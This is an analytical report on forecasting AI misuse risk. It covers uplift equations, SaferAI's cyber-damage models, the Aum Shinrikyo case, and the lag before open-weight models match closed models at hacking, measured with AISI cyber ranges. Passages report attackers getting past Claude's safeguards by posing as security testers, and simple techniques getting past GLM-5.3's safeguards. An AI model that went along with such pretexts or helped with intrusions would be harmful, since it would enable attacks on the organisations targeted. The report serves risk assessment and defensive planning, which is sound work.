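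with the integral running from zero to infinity. For each possible length of attempt, the integral multiplies the chance of success by the share of attempts that last that long, then adds up the results. Uplift is R with the tool minus R without it.

Equation 2 in the published paper, which gives the risk without AI, mistakenly uses the success curve for people who have AI. The paper defines a separate curve for people without AI just above the equation. As written, the equations would give an unrestricted AI model an uplift of zero, because they would subtract a number from itself. The invented example below uses the curve for people without AI in Equation 2.

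| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 6 |
| 6 months | 30% | 2% | 6% | 12 |
| 24 months | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| All attempts | 100% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 28 |

The most persistent people gain the most individually, but 18 of the 28 extra successes come from people who stop within six months. With ten attempts a year, expected successes rise from 0.26 to 0.54 a year, and the average wait for a success falls from nearly four years to just under two.

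#### Why a small saving can produce many more successes

Saving time matters most to actors who would have given up shortly before succeeding. Suppose many groups start the hypothetical project, and each has the same chance of giving up every month. The share still trying after t months is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time before a group gives up. A group has to last 24 months to succeed without the tool and 21 months with it.

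| Average time before giving up | Succeed without the tool | Succeed with the tool | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.65 |
| 12 months | 13.5% | 17.4% | 1.28 |
| 36 months | 51.3% | 55.8% | 1.09 |

In every row, the tool shortens the project by three months. Groups that would have succeeded anyway do so three months sooner. The other groups that succeed with the tool would have given up between months 21 and 24 without it, so the three-month time shift doesn't include them.

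Clymer and colleagues assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time success requires, so they keep the distribution of persistence and the number of attempts per year the same with and without AI. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think users can choose cautious versions of them. The assumption that persistence stays the same looks especially doubtful. After the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues advised companies to prepare for AI making attackers more persistent. If the tool also raised average persistence in the middle row from 12 months to 14, then 22.3 per cent of groups would succeed instead of 17.4 per cent. This increase is larger than the one from saving three months.

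The model also covers cases where the tool arrives partway through an attempt. Clymer and colleagues assume that a person's progress from then on depends only on their current chance of success and the AI they have. In the first example, someone who has worked for six months without the tool has a 2 per cent chance of success. If the curve is roughly straight between the points in the table, someone with the tool would reach that level after about two months. So if the tool arrives at six months, the person who has worked without it continues from the two-month point on the with-tool curve.

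Clymer and colleagues used this assumption to simulate what happens when strong AI help suddenly becomes available to people already making attempts. In their example, yearly risk took three months to exceed a chosen limit. That figure depends on invented inputs, but there will usually be some delay if attempts take months.

### From attack steps to yearly damage

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built more detailed models for cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios. They are phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, flooding websites with traffic, ransomware against small firms and against large ones, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, and espionage by states. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors:

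number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware against small firms, the baseline estimate is 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year.

SaferAI assumes that an attack fails if any of its steps fails, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. This limits how much help with one step can raise the overall chance, much as Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one stage. For example, moving through the victim's network has a 65 per cent chance of success in the baseline. If AI made that step certain to succeed, the chance for the whole attack would rise only from 6.4 to 9.8 per cent.

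The most difficult step can also change as AI improves. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, reports that without AI, attackers in this scenario were more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights than at moving through the network. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving through the network. A bottleneck that an analyst identifies today may therefore not be the bottleneck after the next release.

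#### What the models found

SaferAI estimated the effect of AI by asking how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security test problems of a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model to simulate several experts.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest relative increase. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Higher success rates, more attackers and more damage per attack each mattered in at least one scenario, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

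Estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. That may sometimes be true, but SaferAI also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

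For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage with late-2025 AI ran from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, nearly a 200-fold range. The most likely value, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline multiplies single best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts predicted far larger increases for the same scenario, in places more than ten times as large.

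AI has also improved a great deal since then. SaferAI modelled a second setting, in which AI can solve every problem in SaferAI's two sets of tests, and this setting may now be more relevant. In it, the range for ransomware against small firms is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

#### What multiplication leaves out

SaferAI acknowledges that it has not checked the models against records of real attacks, that it treats the factors as independent, and that it assumes defences stay the same as AI improves. A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that these simplifications could outweigh the benefit of careful estimates for each step. Many more criminals may attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and companies may spend more on defence if losses rise. The commenter would prefer to ask experts directly about total damage, as GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did for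 one type of attack.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a total alone would not show where the risk comes from. Both points are reasonable, but neither solves the problem that the factors depend on each other. If AI doubles both the number of attackers and their success rate, multiplication gives four times as many successful attacks. The true number could be higher if easy profits attract more attackers, or lower if the newcomers are less skilled or the easiest victims run out.

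SaferAI's models also estimate damage per year rather than an acquisition date. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, so criminals already have that capability, and AI changes how much damage they do with it. For a capability nobody has yet, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts may both be zero, and SaferAI notes that justified estimates are hard to produce with its method in such cases.

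### Does hands-on skill limit the speed-up?

Every calculation of this kind depends on which stages the tool doesn't speed up. In biology, these are usually thought to be the stages that need tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. If written advice can't replace that practice, the laboratory stages will take about as long as before and will limit how much sooner the project can finish.

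Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known test of this idea. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria. The cult's biological attacks failed, but it also made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

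Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult's weapons programmes that drew on interviews with its members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the study's second edition. At the launch of the first, Danzig said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The contrast is useful because both programmes had the same leaders and drew on the same wealth, although the staff of one may simply have been better suited to their task.

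Bungling is another possible explanation for the cult's failure. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the cult's approach contributed as much as the difficulty of the task did. For example, the cult went ahead with attacks even though its material had shown no effect on mice. Seeing that failed test as a warning took no hands-on skill, and a competent adviser, human or AI, might have pointed it out. Better advice could therefore have helped the cult in ways that the argument about tacit knowledge doesn't cover.

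Still, correcting one mistake would probably not have been enough. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several obstacles could each have caused it. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain. If it had, it would have struggled to grow the strain, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and its crude release methods would have made few other people ill. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* also identifies obtaining a dangerous strain and releasing it as major obstacles, and concludes that such attacks may be far harder than people have sometimes claimed.

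Suppose a group faces three independent obstacles and has a 10 per cent chance of overcoming each. Its overall chance of success is 0.1 per cent. A tool that removes one obstacle raises this to 1 per cent, while a tool that raises the chance of overcoming each obstacle to 30 per cent raises it to 2.7 per cent. Expert advice on a single step would probably not have saved Aum's programme, but broad help with planning, checking and finding faults might have improved its chances more.

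The cult was also unusually persistent. It tried to make biological weapons in 1990, shut down its facilities when it expected a police raid, and started again in 1992. In Clymer and colleagues' model, it was in the long tail of the persistence distribution, but its chance of success seems to have barely risen with the extra years. For an actor like this, a tool that helps it learn from failure could matter much more than one that speeds up each attempt. The cult could also turn to chemical weapons, so a delay to its biological programme did not prevent mass violence.

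In Active Site's trial, the cell-culture results showed that beginners can acquire some hands-on skill without a teacher, but AI had no clear effect on how many people completed the core tasks.

Hands-on work therefore probably limits the speed-up in biology, although Aum is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because poor judgment contributed to its failure along with poor technique. An analyst modelling such a project could keep each laboratory round close to its baseline length but assume that good advice reduces the number of failed rounds. In the repeated project described earlier, that change alone could bring the date forward by two years.

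## Estimating how soon the tool reaches people who would misuse it

In the hypothetical case, the criminal group gets the tool in month 6 of its project. The tool existed before then, but the group had to wait until it could get a copy it could afford. The time shift depends on when the group starts using the tool, which may be months or years after the tool was invented.

For AI models, the wait before attackers use a new capability has two parts. The first is the spread lag, the time from when a developer has the capability in a restricted system (one kept in-house or offered only with safeguards) to when it appears in an unrestricted system, such as an open-weight model. The second is the time attackers take to notice the tool, set it up and learn to use it. Researchers have measured the spread lag several times, but there is much less evidence on the second part.

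### Why yesterday's capability becomes cheap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability spreads as computing gets cheaper. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

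These improvements lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so more actors can afford to do it (the access effect). They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect). A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first at the biggest developers, then at companies with moderate budgets, and finally among individuals and small groups. By then, the biggest developers have usually built more capable models.

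The cost of a capability can fall very fast. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and from 2012 to 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. At those two rates combined, a fixed capability becomes about 12.7 times cheaper every two years (2 × 2^(24/9)).

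The table applies these rates to an imaginary model that costs $100 million to train. It also assumes that the leading developer doubles its spending every two years, as the largest developers had been doing when the paper came out. "Effective computing" combines extra spending with better chips and algorithms.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Leading developer's spending | Leading developer's effective computing |
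|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $200 million | 25 times the original |
| 4 | $0.6 million | $400 million | 645 times the original |

Any given capability gets cheaper over time, even though the most advanced models get more expensive because developers choose to spend more on each new one. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and in 2022 another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

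At the rates in the table, a group with $1 million would wait more than three and a half years before it could train its own copy of the original model. This estimate is rough, because the algorithm rate comes from image recognition and training a large model also takes skilled engineers. Few criminals would need to wait that long, because they could also pay for a commercial service, download weights that a developer has released, or steal weights. In the simplest version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only what they train themselves, but they later drop that assumption.

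### How to measure a spread lag

Most measurements of the spread lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The method has three steps:

1. Give the open and closed models the same tests.
2. Find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open one.
3. Subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index, which merges many tests into one score. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro, of those two, scored at least as high as Kimi K2.6, so the open-weight model lagged by five months.

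A lag based on one model is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 points. With a score at the bottom of that range, Kimi K2.6 would be behind GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. With a score at the top, it would be ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after it, and there would be no lag.

Averages give a steadier estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. In October 2025, it had estimated three months and about 7 points. The one-month difference is too small to show that open models were falling further behind.

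A variation on the method measures the lag separately for each level of performance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does this for WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, by recording when a closed model and an open model first passed each accuracy threshold. This shows whether the lag is longer at harder levels, but it leaves very few data points for each level.

#### Cyber skills

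The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement for cyber skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The other uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

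The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines the two. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

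The lower figure has better support because AISI had many more short tasks than ranges. But the higher figure may better reflect what an attacker needs, since an attack is a chain of steps. The headline also describes only the best open model available. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not itself a leading model.

Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A criminal may prefer a weaker model that allows dozens of attempts for the price of one.

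Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag with a later model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI's next result concerned a much higher level of skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's latest open-weight model with a closed model from June. The comparison used three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. No open-weight model had reached this level of skill before.

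Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

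These scores don't show that the open model is better. If the two were equally good and had five successes between them in twenty attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would get at least three half the time. Ten attempts per model are also too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. The ranges had no human defenders, so success on them does not mean that either model could break into a well-defended company.

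Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four or five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". But the spread lag should be measured from when the capability first appeared, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using since April. If Kimi K3.1 Pro would also have matched Mythos Preview but no earlier model, the lag is closer to seven months.

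| Source | Published | Tests | Open-weight models | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months after Mythos 5 |

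### What can distort the number

#### The choice of test

The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of test, as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran it on a set of coding, research and office tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 may score higher on these tasks than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the best closed models at the time, so there was hardly any lag on those tests.

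Government testers found Kimi K3 much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The most capable closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

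The Decoder, a technology news site, offers an explanation based on distillation, in which some developers train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that copied Claude's answers would pick up its general skills but little of its hacking skill. That is plausible, but the obstacle did not last long. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges after a few more months, even though Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

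Cyber skills sometimes spread faster than general ones. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall performance to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber performance to that of one from February 2026, so the lag was shorter for cyber.

GLM-5.3's standing against other models varies even among hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. The model found longer attacks harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says the security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models.

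The lag between closed and open models also depends on how reliably the open model has to succeed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, a lag of three to four months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models by then succeeded in six or seven. Malicious actors have acquired a capability only when they can use it reliably, so an analyst should use the later date on which an open model succeeds as often as those closed models did.

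#### Agent software

A model needs software around it to run programs, keep track of a long task and recover from errors. Part of a measured lag may come from this software. When GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

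Anyone can improve this software after a model's release, so an open model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A lag measured in the release month would then overestimate the delay for attackers who improve the software. It could also underestimate the delay for criminal groups if a testing institute's software is better than anything they could write.

#### Release dates and training dates

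Developers often finish training a model long before they release it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable about 114 days after finishing Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

Suppose a closed model finishes training in January and comes out in May, and an open model matches it in October. The lag is five months from release but nine months from the end of training. Defenders who work with the developer before release might use most of those nine months, which is one reason the adaptation buffer can be longer than the published lag.

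The open model can also have more than one release date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, in a short staged release. For an attacker who wants a private copy, the lag ends when the weights are released.

#### Sudden jumps

The same gap in capability between open and closed models can correspond to very different lags in months. Suppose the best open model is 8 points below the best closed one. If closed models have been gaining 2 points a month, the lag is four months. If they gained all 8 points in a single release last month, the open model still matches the best closed model of five weeks ago, so the lag is only about a month. Right after a jump, the lag can be short even though the gap is large.

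This affected AISI's July estimate, which matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before the large jumps that April. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since shown how long it took for one of them.

A new lag between closed and open models has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No open model is known to have solved it, so this lag is censored (it has not ended yet), and an average that leaves it out will be too short. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

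Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles, as a leading company makes an advance and other companies then work out how it was done. They find that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each of three generations, from 8.5 months in the second to 4.8 months in the third. Three generations are very few for a trend. The result also depends on which model they measure from, since open models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than the model used for the 4.8-month figure.

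### Getting the tool sooner

Attackers who can misuse a commercial service don't have to wait for open weights. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got around the safeguards by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

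Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about four months after the general release of Claude Code. The group therefore needed at most about four months to get access to the tool and learn to use it, and it did not have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. One case involving a state group is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary criminals adopt a tool. Earlier campaigns may also have gone undetected.

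Commercial access can spread quickly because companies compete. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to paying customers within three weeks of Mythos Preview's restricted release. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so the delay before attackers can misuse it depends on how long they take to get past them.

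Theft could remove the lag. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might steal a model's weights. A thief could even get a model before its release. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 on the day its training ended would have had it seven months before the public did.

These routes also differ in how long access lasts. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts once it noticed them, but nobody can cut off a person running an open-weight model on private machines. This is a large part of Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe thinks most of the criminal economy could gain from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once, so a weaker model that criminals control may matter more than a stronger one they can't reach.

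Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) similarly found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial interest in that comparison. But AISI also met almost no resistance from GLM-5.2, and none from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

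#### How much alarm do open models justify?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued against alarm over them in April 2026 and reconsidered in October. The evidence had changed a good deal between the two essays. In April, Mythos Preview had just become the first model of any kind to complete The Last Ones. By October, an open model had completed it too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from the end of that month in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

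There are still reasons not to overstate the risk. Large open models need expensive hardware or a rented server, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models' performance took up to a year to reach machines that consumers own. The same models also help defenders find flaws. But open models' lag of several months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system, so it is no longer much of a reason to delay preparing for them.

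### The lag in the invented case

Suppose a developer built the tool the criminal group later uses, finishing it in month 2 of the group's project, and kept it restricted. An unrestricted version comes out in month 6, as the example assumes, if the spread lag is four months, or in month 9 if the lag is seven months. The group doesn't need the tool until Stage 2 starts in month 12, so with either lag the group still finishes in month 21.

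| Spread lag | Tool reaches the group | Project finishes in month | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 6 | 21 | 3 months |
| 7 months | Month 9 | 21 | 3 months |
| 10 months | Month 12 | 21 | 3 months |
| 12 months | Month 14 | 22.5 | 1.5 months |
| 14 months | Month 16 | 24 | None |

This group has slack in its schedule, so its time shift is the same at any lag within AISI's July estimate. Between 10 and 14 months, however, each extra month of lag shortens the time shift by about three weeks. If the group also needs three months to learn the tool, the lag starts to reduce the time shift at 7 months instead of 10. Every month of delay would affect a different group that was ready to start Stage 2 in month 6, so an analyst needs to know how far along the attackers are as well as how fast the tool is spreading.

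## Comparing the attackers' date with the defenders' date

With the tool, the hypothetical criminal group acquires the capability in month 21 instead of month 24. Its potential victims expect to be ready in month 25. The exposure window is the time when attackers have the capability and defenders are not yet ready. Shortening the two-year project by three months lengthens this window from one month to four.

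That calculation treats both dates as certain. If they are uncertain, the shift still matters, but by much less than a factor of four.

### When neither date is certain

The gap is the defenders' date minus the attackers' date. A positive gap is an exposure window of that length, and there is no window if the gap is negative, because the defenders finished first. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, so that it has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a year of its average. The average gap is one month without the tool and four months with it.

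| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Window if both dates are certain | 1 month | 4 months |
| Chance that attackers come first | 53% | 63% |
| Expected exposure | 5.3 months | 7.1 months |

Expected exposure rises by a third. Both figures are larger than the average gap because exposure can't fall below zero, so cases where defenders finish early don't offset cases where they finish late. If attackers were equally likely to lead by 13 months or trail by 11, the average gap would be one month but the average exposure would be 6.5 months.

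For an average gap μ and a standard deviation σ, the formula is

expected exposure = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point, and φ is the curve's height at that point. Without the tool, the formula gives 1 × 0.5332 + 12 × 0.3976, or 5.3 months. With the tool, it gives 4 × 0.6306 + 12 × 0.3774, or 7.1 months.

Each month of time shift adds expected exposure equal to one month multiplied by the probability that attackers lead. Moving the attackers' date a month earlier makes the window a month longer if they already lead, but adds nothing if defenders are comfortably ahead. In the example, the probability that attackers lead rises from 53 to 63 per cent over the three-month shift and averages a little over 58 per cent, so the shift adds about 1.75 months. An analyst who knows only that the two sides are roughly level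 can therefore estimate, without the formula, that each month of shift adds about half a month of expected exposure.

The relative increase depends heavily on how uncertain the gap is. If the gap's standard deviation were 3 months instead of 12, the tool would raise expected exposure from 1.8 months to 4.1, more than double. The standard deviation is 12 months if each side's date has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months and the two dates are independent. They may not be independent, because progress in AI could speed up both sides. With a correlation of 0.5 between the dates, the standard deviation of the gap would fall to about 8.5 months.

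### Cases where a few months change little

The table applies the same three-month shift to different starting positions, again with a standard deviation of 12 months.

| Average position without the tool | Chance that attackers come first | Expected exposure | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders 24 months ahead | 2%, rising to 4% | 0.1 months, rising to 0.2 | 3 days |
| Attackers 1 month ahead | 53%, rising to 63% | 5.3 months, rising to 7.1 | 53 days |
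| Attackers 24 months ahead | 98%, rising to 99% | 24.1 months, rising to 27.1 | 90 days |

If defenders are two years ahead, the tool nearly doubles the chance that the attackers' date comes first but adds only three days of expected exposure. If attackers are two years ahead, almost every day by which the tool shifts their date adds a day of exposure, but total exposure grows by only an eighth, and the attackers' date was already likely to come first.

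In an extreme version of the last row, the defenders never finish. Over ten years, the group would have the capability for 96 months without the tool and 99 months with it. Preventing the shift would shorten that time by three months, whereas finishing the defences by month 60 would shorten it by 60. In such a case, delaying the tool is a poor substitute for working on the defences, unless that work depends on the delay.

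The window also stays the same length if the tool brings both dates forward equally. If defenders also finish three months sooner, in month 22, the window still lasts one month but starts earlier. But a tool that halves the time a task takes on each side may not move both dates by the same amount. Suppose AI halves the time defenders need to write their fixes, but writing fixes took only two of their 25 months, and testing, approvals and installation took the rest. Defenders then finish in month 24, and the window lasts three months.

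Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raise this problem for AI research as a whole. If AI systems do more of the research, dangerous capabilities and defences could both arrive sooner, and their order might change. In their example, faster research would favour defenders if forecasting when and how people might attack is easier to automate than help with weapons. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. Institutions also take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and faster research may not hurry them, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress could push governments to act. Attackers and defenders could still gain equally, but it would be strange to assume this without evidence.

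### Using the time before a capability spreads

Defenders can start preparing before attackers have a capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones the "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what malicious actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that regulators can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, but that keeping a fixed capability out of everyone's hands means watching more people every year, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Restrictions would become more invasive and less effective. Toner therefore supports short delays but not permanent ones, and would use the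 time to put defences in place, such as better security at power and water companies, screening of DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment.

Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by postponing the date when the capability becomes widely available, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. Suppose a capability spreads seven months after its first demonstration and defenders need 12 months to prepare. If they start at the demonstration, they are exposed for five months. A forecast that lets them start three months earlier cuts this to two months, and so does a restriction that delays the spread by three months. With both, the defenders finish a month before the capability spreads.

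In theory, the two methods are equally valuable, but a forecast doesn't stop anyone from using the tool for good purposes. However, forecasts only help if defenders believe them. Toner thought AI companies' own tests had already given clear enough warning about AI helping novices make known pathogens, and that the buffer for that capability had begun. Someone who doubts those tests would date the start of the buffer later and have less time to prepare.

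Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short. A new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might also arrive together, or power companies might find their systems too hard to overhaul. These risks mean that a buffer of a given length doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't make permanent restriction more practical.

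#### What it means to be ready

The defenders' date needs as clear a definition as the attackers' date. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts before the last three steps, while controls on AI act before the first two.

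A criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing passwords. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find so that fewer such emails arrive, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train employees to recognise the emails, which is defence. It can also limit the damage once the criminal gets into its systems, for instance by planting misleading documents among the real ones, which is a remedy.

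A company may finish its work on avoidance, defence and remedy at very different times. If it has tested backups by month 10 but can't keep intruders out until month 25, attacks between months 21 and 25 will succeed more often than later ones but may do little lasting damage. A single date doesn't show this difference, so an analyst could give each kind of work its own date, or at least state which one "ready" refers to.

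### How quickly attackers exploit a known flaw

Software flaws provide the best data on both dates, because attackers and defenders race over thousands of them every year. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Any machine without the fix is then open to attack.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before a fix was available. The figures come from Google, which owns the security firm Mandiant.

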